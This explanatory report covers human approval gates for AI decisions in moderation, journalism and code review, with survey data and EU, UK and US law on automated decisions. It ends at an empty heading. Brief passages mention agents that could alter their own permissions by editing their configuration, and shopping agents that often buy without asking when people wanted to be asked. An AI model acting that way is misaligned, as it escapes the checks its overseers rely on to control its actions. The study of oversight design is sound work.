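# Human approval of high-stakes AI decisions in content moderation, creative work and quality control

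## What an approval gate is

An approval gate is a point in an automated process at which a proposed action waits until a person approves, changes or rejects it. Offices used such gates long before AI, for example by requiring a second signature on large payments. Gates now matter in AI design because AI systems do work that people used to do. They remove posts and lock accounts on social media, draft stories in newsrooms, and write and test code in software teams. Operators can let a system's actions go ahead or hold some of them for a person to review. Review takes staff time and delays decisions, so people usually argue for gates where the stakes are high, meaning that a wrong decision would do severe harm, affect many people or be hard to undo.

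*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) calls a person a "gate" if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution, and a "switch" if the process runs by default and the person can only stop or redirect it. It places the border between levels 5 and 6 of a scale of automation published in 2000. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. The scale treats this as one more step towards automation, but it changes what happens when the reviewer is absent, because the level 6 system will act without them and the level 5 system will not.

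The designer of a gate has to decide what happens when nobody answers. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) describes a design for enforcing company rules on AI agents (programs in which a model acts through software tools). In this design, an approved action continues, a rejected one ends, and one that gets no decision in time either ends or stays on hold. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds the option of proceeding with a "safe default". The mechanism is still a gate if that default is harmless, such as saving a draft, but it is a veto window if the default is the proposed action itself.

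A gate also needs protection from the system it controls. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing platform whose agents may edit files in a user's project folders without asking. They need confirmation to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because they could otherwise alter their own permissions by changing their configuration.

### Other places where a person can stand

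A person can check an AI system's decisions in several ways that are not gates. They differ in when the check takes place, which cases the person sees, and what happens if nobody checks.

| Arrangement | When the check happens | Cases a person sees | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Before the action takes effect | Every proposal held at the gate | The action does not happen |
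| Live monitoring with power to interrupt | While the system is acting | Whatever the monitor notices | The action goes ahead |
| After-the-fact review | After the action, while someone can still reverse it | Decisions that the organisation selects | The decision stands |
| Appeal | After the action, when someone affected objects | Contested decisions only | The decision stands |
| Sampled review | Usually after the action | A chosen fraction of decisions | The decision stands, and a decline in quality may go unnoticed |
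| Automatic check by a second model | Before or after the action | None, unless the check passes cases on | Software settles the matter |

An approval gate holds decisions until a person approves them, even if a batch waits all night for a signature. If a reviewer first looks at an account after it has been disabled, even ten seconds after, that is after-the-fact review. Baum and Laux also base their distinction on whether a person can intervene before the decision takes effect.

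Unlike the rest, sampled review is meant to estimate how good the decisions are or to catch a decline, and correcting an individual case is a side benefit. Baum and Laux describe periodic log review as a way for the reviewer to adjust the system's future behaviour, since the decisions in the log have already been made. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of oversight staff, places its setting in this category.

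Live monitoring requires two separate things, which *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) calls monitoring and intervention. The person must be able to notice the problem, and must have the opportunity and resources to stop, override or modify what the system is doing. An operator watching warehouse robots on a dashboard may be able to do both. In Baum and Laux's example of a self-driving car braking in an emergency, nobody can do both, because the braking is over before a human could react.

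Escalation means passing a case from the model to a person because it is risky, unclear or outside the model's remit, so only some cases reach an approval gate. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run on their own until a risk signal appears, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence, and then halt for human input. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes selecting cases with rules that block some actions outright, allow others and leave the rest to a human. The rules are meant to prevent "approval fatigue", in which people click approve by reflex. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a web-browsing agent that uses a model to select the cases, with instructions to require approval for anything irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever it is unsure. The person at that gate depends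 on two models, one that proposes the action and one that judges whether a human needs to see it.

### Three decisions, from proposal to effect

The process that can end in a disabled account starts when a model or a user's report marks a post as breaking the rules. The platform removes the post and may add a strike to the account. *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, explains when Instagram and Facebook disable accounts. Strikes expire after a year, and Meta disables accounts at scale once they reach a set number of strikes. Meta can also disable an account for a single grave violation, and it judges those cases one by one. The user is affected immediately and may lose customers as well as friends.

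A gate would require a person's approval between the threshold and the lockout. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta instead promises that people make the final decision on appeals of account disablement. By then the account is already disabled, and a user who does not appeal never reaches that person. Even an appeal may not reach a person. Many users told the Board that their appeals seemed to have had no human oversight, and some said that Meta had denied them within moments. The Board does not consider running the same decision through the same automated process an effective appeal. Meta also assigns people to inform law enforcement when the law requires it. Requiring a person's approval before each report goes out would be a true gate, and a report to the police is difficult to withdraw once sent.

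**Publishing an AI-drafted article.** In January 2026 the *Plain Dealer*, a newspaper in Cleveland, hired an editor to lead an AI "rewrite desk" (Oremus and Nover, 2026; Business Report, 2026). An AI tool turns a reporter's notes into a draft, which must pass two approval gates before publication. The editor reviews it first, and then the reporter who gathered the facts gives it a final review. The *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) reports that invented facts do arise in the drafts and that the newsroom relies on a series of checks to deal with them.

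At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, one model suggests a headline, search terms and other details for each new article, and a second model checks the suggestion before any journalist sees it (Trattner, 2026, *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment*). In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six attempts across the newsrooms that use the system. This saves journalists some reading, but the approval gate is the check that a journalist then makes of the remaining suggestions. In some newsrooms, an editor checks them too.

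Some AI text reaches readers without passing an approval gate. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025) covers content, such as chatbot answers, that a newsroom publishes without prior human review and monitors regularly. An editor could not approve each answer without making the reader wait.

**Merging an AI-written code change.** Programmers propose changes to a shared codebase in a "pull request", and the changes become part of the codebase when someone merges it. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two gates for changes written by Copilot, GitHub's coding agent. The first is for the automated workflows that build and test the software. These workflows can have access to passwords and other secrets, so they do not run on Copilot's changes until a person clicks a button. The second gate is before the merge, in any repository that requires approvals.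 Approval from the person who asked Copilot for the change does not count, so another reviewer has to approve it.

Administrators can remove both human approvals. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets the workflows run without waiting for approval. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced a feature that lets Copilot's approval count towards the required number. This feature is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. If the rule requires one approval and Copilot supplies it, a model's automatic check has replaced the human gate, though the rule still reads "one approval required". GitHub cancels an approval, whether Copilot's or a person's, if someone adds new code afterwards. This is sensible for any gate, since the reviewer approved only the earlier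 version.

### How the model errs and how the reviewer errs

A model can act when it should not, or fail to act when it should. In content moderation, it might disable an innocent person's account or leave a death threat online. When writing an article, it might include an invented quotation or omit the main point. When changing code, it might break something or overlook a file that also needed changing.

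The reviewer at a gate can also make mistakes, either by approving a wrong proposal or by rejecting a right one. The model's error rate and the rates of these two mistakes together describe the model and the reviewer.

- The **error rate, p**, is the share of the model's proposals that are wrong, for a stated kind of case.
- The **detection rate, d**, is the share of those wrong proposals that the reviewer catches.
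- The **false rejection rate, f**, is the share of the model's correct proposals that the reviewer wrongly rejects or changes.

The words "for a stated kind of case" matter because error rates can differ between tasks. At Bergens Tidende, a Norwegian regional daily, an AI model writes short versions of finished stories. When Trattner asked, the newspaper's development editor guessed that about one in ten needs a fix, which would make p about 0.1, and said that the model almost never invents facts. A colleague at the parent company, Schibsted Media, told Trattner that invented facts are "surprisingly common". Both may be right, since the editor was talking about one narrow task and the colleague about AI-generated content in general.

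Suppose a model writes 1,000 summaries with p = 0.1, and the reviewer has d = 0.8 and f = 0.05. The reviewer catches 80 of the 100 faulty summaries and lets 20 through, and unnecessarily rejects or rewrites 45 of the 900 sound ones. In general, a share p(1 − d) of all proposals is wrong but approved, and a share (1 − p)f is right but rejected or altered. Any estimate of whether a gate's benefits outweigh its drawbacks starts from these two shares.

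It takes both d and f to judge a reviewer. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing people who work with AI, treats checking as a problem in signal detection, the statistical theory of telling a signal from noise. The paper's hit rate (errors corrected) corresponds to d, and its false-alarm rate (true statements changed) to f. The two combine into a measure of how well the person tells wrong from right:

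d′ = Φ⁻¹(d) − Φ⁻¹(f)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, and d′ ("d-prime") is a different quantity from the detection rate d. A reviewer with d = 0.9 and f = 0.05 has a d′ of about 2.9. Another who catches 90% of errors but rejects 40% of sound work has a d′ of about 1.5. If an employer counts only the errors caught, these two reviewers look equally good, and a reviewer who rejects everything scores highest. The paper's remedy is to mix true but surprising statements in with the errors and count how many of the true statements the person changes.

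All three rates describe only the model's proposals, so they don't capture cases where it should have acted but didn't. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules. The model proposes to remove 80 posts, 72 correctly and 8 wrongly, so p is again 0.1. A flawless reviewer (d = 1, f = 0) approves the 72 correct removals and stops the 8 wrong ones. The other 28 rule-breaking posts stay up, and the reviewer never sees them. No change to the gate can catch these posts, so somebody has to check what the model left alone, either by sampling it or by reading users' reports.

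The Oversight Board's case contains both kinds of complaint. Two Instagram posts showed a bullseye over a journalist's face. Meta did not review them promptly, and they came to its attention only after she complained to Meta employees she knew. Someone approving removals could not have helped her sooner, because until then there was no removal to approve. The Board also received more than 750 public comments, many from people who said Meta had permanently disabled their accounts for child sexual exploitation content they had not posted. If their claims are true, this is the sort of error a gate can catch.

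How much a reviewer misses at an approval gate depends partly on what they already know. At Bergens Tidende, a typical fault in the short versions of stories is a missing main point. The reporter notices because they wrote the story, but someone given only the summary would have nothing to compare it with. Similarly, a programmer who reads only the changed lines of code may not notice that the model failed to change a file it should have changed.

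### What "human in the loop" leaves open

Companies and regulators often describe human involvement in AI as having a "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase to three separate traditions. In aviation, the human is meant to prevent unintended harm. In the debate on autonomous weapons, the human is meant to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning, to supply feedback for training. Only the weapons tradition describes anything like an approval gate. Baum and Laux found computer scientists using the phrase both for an annotator who labels training examples and for a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation.

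All three decisions traced above can carry the label. At the *Plain Dealer*, two people read each AI draft before it is published. On Instagram, a person may get involved only after the account has been disabled and its owner has appealed. In a GitHub repository, whether a person must approve depends on settings that an outsider may not be able to see. Even one company's wording can vary. On its enforcement page, Meta gives people the "final decision" on appeals of disabled accounts, but in a separate announcement from the same month, Meta (2026) wrote that people will "play a key role" in them, which could mean much less.

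Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, argue that the vagueness helps sellers, much as vague "green" labels do. They suggest asking whether the human is involved in training or in live decisions, whether the machine acts unless stopped or only when told to, and what evidence there is that the human has any effect. A researcher quoted in the Center for Journalism Ethics' *As AI changes the media landscape, how can local news keep pace?* (2026) made a similar complaint about newsrooms that promise a "man in the loop": "But when and how much oversight do you have?"

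Naming the arrangement specifies when the check happens, but not whether it works. Baum and Laux point out that someone who must click "approve" on every decision, and does so without exercising judgement, is in the loop by any definition but oversees nothing. That person's d and f are both zero, so the gate delays decisions without changing them.

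## Where people want a human to sign off

One argument for approval gates is that the public wants them. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 support this for decisions about jobs, parole and medical care, but much less for routine office tasks. Few of the surveys cover approval gates directly, though. Some cover whether AI may assist a human, and others whether it may act without telling anyone, so the exact wording of the questions matters.

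### Sensitive decisions about individuals

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. It covered decisions about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. Fewer than 10% would let AI make the final call on any of these without human supervision. For hiring, 34% would let AI assist but not make the final call, compared with 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54%, depending on the decision, wanted no AI involved.

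An employer who adds human sign-off to an AI hiring tool therefore satisfies fewer than half of the respondents, even counting those who would let AI decide alone. "Assist" could also mean either sorting applications for a manager who reads them all or proposing rejections for the manager to approve with a click. The researchers drew the sample from an opt-in panel and weighted it to match the population. An earlier state survey gave similar results. In Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey*, 7% to 9% would let AI make the final decision.

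Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, used a stronger sample of 5,023 US adults, whom the Pew Research Center had recruited by randomly sampling home addresses. About six in ten wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives, but the survey did not ask whether a person should approve AI's decisions. Most thought AI should play at least a small role in identifying criminal suspects (61%) and searching for benefit fraud (70%). These figures suggest more acceptance of AI than the Rutgers figures on parole. One possible reason is that people still have to investigate and judge after a suspect is identified, whereas a parole decision ends the process. It is also easy to agree to "at least a small role".

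HR Reporter's *Canadians prefer human judgment over AI for high-stakes HR decisions* covers a November 2025 Harris Poll of 504 Canadian hiring managers and 502 other adults. Among hiring managers, 70% wanted to keep people involved in deciding layoffs, and 75% in handling grievances. The figures for employed job seekers were 67% and 70%. Express Employment Professionals, which published the poll, is a staffing firm that makes money by placing human workers. Being "involved" in a layoff decision could also mean much less than approving it.

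### News and other creative work

In news, people care more about who leads the work than about whether someone checks it. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) draws on a YouGov survey of about 2,000 people in each of six countries (Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US). On average, 12% were comfortable with news made entirely by AI, and 21% if there was some human oversight. Comfort rose to 43% for news made mostly by a human with some help from AI, and to 62% for news made entirely by a human.

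Comfort also depended on the task, with 55% accepting AI for correcting spelling and grammar, 41% for writing a headline, and only 26% for creating a realistic image when no photograph was available.

Readers may also doubt that journalists check AI output before publishing it. Only 33% of respondents thought journalists always or often do this. The figure was 57% among people who strongly trust the news and 19% among those who strongly distrust it. Most readers have never seen a newsroom at work, so their answers probably reflect their general opinion of the press.

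The evidence on other creative work mostly concerns whether a person or AI should make it. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School asked 2,357 US adults about using AI in 940 occupations. An article on the research reposted by SUFE, a university, *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), lists artists among the roughly 12% of occupations where respondents felt strong moral repugnance towards automation. According to TinyFish, a company that sells web agents, a Stanford survey of 1,500 workers found that enjoying a task was the strongest predictor of not wanting AI to take it over. Requiring human approval of AI work does little for an illustrator who wants to keep drawing, or for a buyer who wants a picture drawn by a person.

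### Quality checks and routine actions

People who use AI at work want someone to check it, mostly because they have seen it make mistakes. HR Dive, a trade news site, reported on a January 2026 survey of 1,000 US adults who use AI at work. Only 17% called workplace AI reliable without human oversight, while 35% called it reliable with "light review" and another 35% with "dedicated oversight". Their complaints included missing details or context (42%) and answers that sounded confident but were wrong (32%). Connext Global, which commissioned the survey, supplies outsourced staff and so benefits if companies think that AI needs human supervision. The survey also combines all kinds of work, so a factory or a software team can't use it to decide which outputs to check.

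Executives accept a good deal of unannounced action by AI. Gillespie (2026), in *45% of execs limit human AI oversight to high-stakes work*, reports a July 2026 survey of 518 US directors, vice-presidents and top executives. All worked at companies with at least 100 employees and a formal AI policy. The survey asked what AI could do without telling them first:

| Action by AI | Executives who would accept it unannounced |
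|---|---|
| Updating a customer record | 79% |
| Scheduling a meeting with someone outside the company | 72% |
| Posting to the company's social media account | 61% |
| Approving a budget item under $1,000 | 60% |

Some of the remaining 39% may want to know about a post in advance without having to approve it. The figure is therefore an upper limit on demand for an approval step only if everyone who wants that step also wants advance notice. Gillespie comments, "Touch the budget, and most want a human in the room", but 60% were comfortable with the budget item. Zapier, which published the survey, sells automation software, including a feature that pauses a workflow for human approval, so it can gain both when companies automate more and when they add approval steps.

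In the same survey, 66% of companies said they base their approval policies on regulation, 52% on whether the action can be undone, and 49% on its dollar value or business impact.

The type of decision may do more than the respondent's job to explain why managers appear to trust AI more than the public does. Zapier's respondents judged actions on their own company's records and money, while Rutgers respondents judged decisions that can change a person's life. In the Canadian poll, hiring managers and job seekers considered the same personnel decisions, and the managers were slightly more in favor of keeping people involved.

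Consumers also want more control over some actions than others. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues had 20 people book holiday rentals or shop online using what they thought was a web agent but was actually a researcher. According to MacDailyNews' *Apple studies what real users expect from AI agents* (2026), people wanted more control when the agent made purchases, changed account or payment details, or contacted others for them. Those unfamiliar with the interface wanted the agent to pause for confirmation even when the risk was low. A companion paper by Liang, Barik and colleagues (2025), *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, lists permission to proceed among the features that designers should consider for high-impact actions. The study can suggest where people may want a veto, but 20 participants are too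 few to estimate how many people want one.

A single rule is hard to set because people differ in when they want to be asked. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a study of shopping agents, found that whether an agent should buy without asking depends partly on the price, the urgency and whether the purchase is reversible. Current models often went ahead when people would have wanted them to ask. The answer also varied from person to person, and a few examples labelled by a given person were a better guide to when that person wanted to be asked than any prompt or choice of model in the study.

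### Content review

The evidence is thinnest for content review, because none of the figures above concern removing posts or disabling accounts. Zapier's social media question was about publishing a company's own posts. The hundreds of people who complained to the Oversight Board about disabled accounts chose to write in, so their complaints can't show what users in general want.

The findings on hiring and parole may partly apply to account bans, since a ban also singles out one person and can cost them their income. But moderation also affects other people. A user who would want a person to approve a ban on their own account might want a threat against them removed at once, and waiting for human approval would delay that. A useful survey would cover both situations and state how long the review would take.

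### Accuracy and accountability

People may want a human to sign off because they expect a person to catch mistakes. They may also want accountability: somebody who listens to their case, can explain the decision and has to answer for it.

If a hiring model had an error rate of 1%, lower than any person's, it would make 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. A reviewer who catches half of them (d = 0.5) and wrongly overturns 2% of the sound decisions (f = 0.02) would correct 5 mistakes and add about 20. With a model this accurate, sign-off improves accuracy only if the reviewer is unusually good at picking out the rare errors. But a rejected applicant may still want to tell someone that the gap in their work history was due to illness, and to hear a reason from a person who is responsible for the outcome.

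Friis and Riley found that the public supported automating 30% of occupations with current AI, and 58% if AI could do the job better and more cheaply than people, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Much of the resistance was therefore about performance, though opposition to automating clergy, childcare workers and therapists did not change. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* similarly found that most opponents of AI would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. Both studies concern the use of AI in general, so they don't show whether human sign-off would satisfy the people who object.

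An experiment on hiring comes closer to that question. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 US job seekers to choose between two hiring systems, eight times each. The researchers randomly varied who made the decision, how often the system wrongly rejected qualified applicants, and what an applicant could do about a rejection, to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that someone would choose a system.

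| Change to the hiring system | Effect on choice (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| AI screens first and a human decides among the rest, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| A human reviews the case again after a rejection | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
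| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

Each description gave an error rate for the system as a whole. Respondents strongly preferred a human decider, even though, if they took that rate at face value, a human did not reduce their risk of wrongful rejection. They also did not value an appeal more when the system made more mistakes, although they should have if they wanted it only to correct errors. The value of an appeal changed by less than three points between error rates of 10% and 30%.

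These results suggest that people want more than accuracy from a human, but they do not prove that people want accountability. Wang and colleagues point out that a concern for dignity or a distrust of unaccountable systems would produce the same pattern. Respondents may also have doubted that appeals would work well at a company whose system made many mistakes. Even the best system offered wrongly rejected 10% of qualified applicants, which is far from the nearly perfect model imagined above.

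Accuracy and accountability can call for different arrangements. An anonymous reviewer with the right skills may be enough for accuracy. Accountability requires someone the applicant can reach, who can hear new facts and change the result. That person could act on appeal, so accountability alone does not justify requiring human approval before every decision. European law has separate provisions for human oversight and for a person's right to contest some automated decisions. Accuracy is usually the main concern in checks on machine parts or software, but both matter when someone is banned or rejected.

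### Why stated wishes are weak evidence

Surveys of whether people want a human reviewer don't measure that reviewer's detection rate or false rejection rate. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research in which reviewers deferred to the AI's recommendation or made its decisions less accurate. People who ask to approve an agent's actions may also approve the requests without checking them.

Hypothetical questions also leave out the time and effort that review takes. The job seekers in the experiment could choose an appeal without waiting for it or preparing a case. Riley makes a related point about his own survey in the article that SUFE reposted. He says people may become less comfortable with automation when it starts happening.

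Surveys of companies that already use approval gates are also inconclusive. In the Zapier survey, 49% of executives whose companies had suffered AI-related problems said their workplace had too much oversight, compared with 9% at other companies. Gillespie suggests that heavy review may lead to rubber-stamping, or that companies that watch AI closely may notice more of its failures. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. Gillespie also writes that companies approving every feasible action get no better output than those checking only high-stakes work, but the published results include no measure of output quality.

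People can value a hearing even when it has no effect. Wang and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Lind, Kanfer and Earley, in which people saw a decision as fairer if they had a chance to speak, even when they spoke too late to change the outcome. A company could make its decisions seem fairer by adding a reviewer who listens but never changes a decision.

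## Sensitive decisions where the law requires a person

In several places, the law already gives people part of what they say they want in surveys when a decision concerns their credit, job, benefits, medical care or insurance. Few of these laws require a person to approve the decision before it takes effect. Some let a machine decide first and require the organisation to provide a person if someone objects. Others require only that a person can step in.

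| Rule | Decisions it covers | Human role | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR, Article 22) | Those with legal or similarly significant effects, such as refusing credit | A person takes part in the decision. If an exception applies, a person usually has to step in only on request. | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Those made with "high-risk" AI systems | A person can understand, override and stop the system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system |
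| UK data protection law | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | A person takes part if the decision uses sensitive data, with exceptions. Otherwise a person steps in on request. | In force since 5 February 2026 |
| California privacy rules | Lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare | None required, but a business with real human involvement escapes other duties | Businesses must comply by 1 January 2027 |
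| US state insurance laws | Refusals to pay on medical grounds | A doctor or other clinician reviews the claim before the refusal | In force in many states |

### Article 22 and the credit score

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

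Under Article 22, a person must by default take part before the decision takes effect. But if a bank can show that instant automated decisions are necessary for its loan contracts, it may refuse an applicant within seconds and offer human review only afterwards.

The word "solely" seems to let companies avoid the rule easily by adding a person at the end of the process. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a case in which that person worked for a different company. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to lenders. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her, it gave her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business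 partners made the actual decisions.

The CJEU's judgment in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) applies three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. The judges held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a credit score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. On the third condition, the judges relied on the German court's finding that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases when the score is too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself the automated decision.

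The judges also reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank could not give her one because it generally does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score. The CJEU called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle", which applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

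A loan officer's signature therefore does not take a score outside Article 22 if the officer follows the score almost every time. The ruling's reach is less certain. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, points out that the result depends on how banks in fact used the score. Article 22 might not apply to the score if a bank often lent to people with low scores after looking at their income and savings, but the judgment gives no percentage for how often would be enough. Hamburg's data protection regulator thinks the reasoning can apply to AI systems generally, according to Boardman and Lölfing in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. On that view, Article 22 would also apply to an AI system's ranking of job applicants if an employer's managers almost always accept it.

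A reviewer who almost always agrees with a model may still be reviewing its proposals carefully. If only 1% of the proposals are wrong, a perfect reviewer will agree with the model 99% of the time, while someone who approves everything unread will agree 100% of the time. Their records will look almost the same, differing only in how they handled the wrong proposals.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new text would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In May, a draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents national governments, kept the right but settled a long-disputed point about the contract exception by saying that automation can be "necessary" even if a person could do the same job. The Council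 agreed its negotiating position on 21 October, after further revisions. *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Parliament had not adopted a position by then and that talks cannot begin until it does. The existing article still applies.

### What the AI Act adds

Unlike Article 22, which regulates decisions, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. These systems include most AI used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness, decide who is eligible for public benefits, or price life and health insurance.

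The official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires that overseers be able to interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

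These duties do not require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect. An employer could let a system reject applicants immediately, and have a trained employee monitor the results and reverse bad decisions, without obviously breaking Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR would be the greater obstacle. The AI Act requires something like prior approval only for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

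These requirements do not apply yet. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to the law firm Cooley, it entered into force on 27 July. Under the amended *Article 113*, systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, must comply from 2 December 2027. Those that are high-risk because they are part of a product under EU safety law, such as many medical devices, must comply from 2 August 2028. Until the new rules apply, Article 22 is the main EU-wide rule for a rejected borrower or applicant who wants a human to look at the case.

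### The United Kingdom moves the person to the end

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, including Article 22, but has since replaced that article through section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This wording makes it clearer than the EU text does that a purely formal signature is not enough. The Act does not define "meaningful", but it requires anyone deciding whether human involvement is meaningful to consider how far profiling produced the decision, and it lets the government settle particular cases by regulation.

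The Act also removes the general ban on solely automated significant decisions. The remaining ban mostly covers decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin or political opinions. For other significant decisions, the organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A British employer can therefore let software reject applicants without a person's approval, as long as it uses no sensitive data and provides human intervention for those who object. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes this as a shift from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)*, counts it among the biggest departures from EU data protection law since Brexit. On 31 March 2026, the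 regulator opened a consultation on guidance.

Other parts of section 80 set different standards for the police and the intelligence services. The police may withhold the usual safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision, with meaningful human involvement, as soon as they reasonably can. For the intelligence services, a decision does not count as "entirely automated" if a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it, even if they never used that opportunity.

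### American rules reward or require a reviewer

Businesses can avoid some duties under California's privacy rules by having a human reviewer. The duties apply when technology replaces, or "substantially" replaces, human decision-making in significant decisions about a person. Businesses must then give people notice, a chance to opt out and access to information about the technology's use, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to meet these duties, according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* (2025).

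The duties do not arise if a human is involved in the decision, because the technology has then not replaced anyone. That gives businesses a motive to appoint reviewers in name only, so the definition of "human involvement" matters. Faegre Drinker (2025), another law firm, quotes its three parts. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision based on that analysis. A manager who approves a list of rejections without opening any of the applications fails the second part. A business that keeps its automated process can also avoid offering an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with the power to overturn the decision.

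American law comes closest to requiring human approval in health insurance. In many states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer rejects it for medical reasons. California's Senate Bill 1120, in effect since January 2025, applies this principle to AI. Software may not deny, delay or change care on the ground that it is medically unnecessary. Only a licensed physician or another qualified clinician may do that, after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. State insurance laws have a large gap, because federal law generally exempts employers that pay their workers' claims themselves. Not every state requires a clinician for every medical decision, as Utah's pilots of AI prescribing show.

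### The test these rules share

Reviewers can change a decision only if they have enough information, competence, time and authority. No single law lists all four conditions in these words, but most of them appear in several of the rules. California's definition covers information, competence and authority. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act cover competence and authority, and the duty to support overseers could extend to time. Guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018 require human involvement under Article 22 of the GDPR to be more than a "token gesture". The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

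The reviewer needs **information** beyond the model's output. Someone who sees only a credit score of 410 can confirm that it is below the threshold of 450, but cannot tell whether the credit agency has confused two people with the same name.

The **competence** a reviewer needs depends on why the organisation wants one. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argue that a reviewer checking accuracy has to know the subject, while one checking legal compliance has to know the rules on automated decisions. A recruiter may be able to notice that a model has misread a career break but not that it rejects women more often than men, because that pattern shows up only across many cases.

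**Time** is the condition the rules cover in the least detail, and none of them sets a minimum. A fixed minimum would be crude, since some cases are obvious. But time is the easiest condition for an outsider to check. Although a regulator cannot observe a reviewer's judgement, it can calculate the average time per case from the hours worked and the number of cases.

A reviewer with formal **authority** to overrule the model may still avoid doing so, because each disagreement requires a written justification or lowers their productivity score.

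A reviewer who meets all four conditions can overrule the AI but may still miss most of its errors. The detection rate (d) and false rejection rate (f) measure whether the reviewer overrules it in the right cases, but most existing legal requirements concern the four conditions.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

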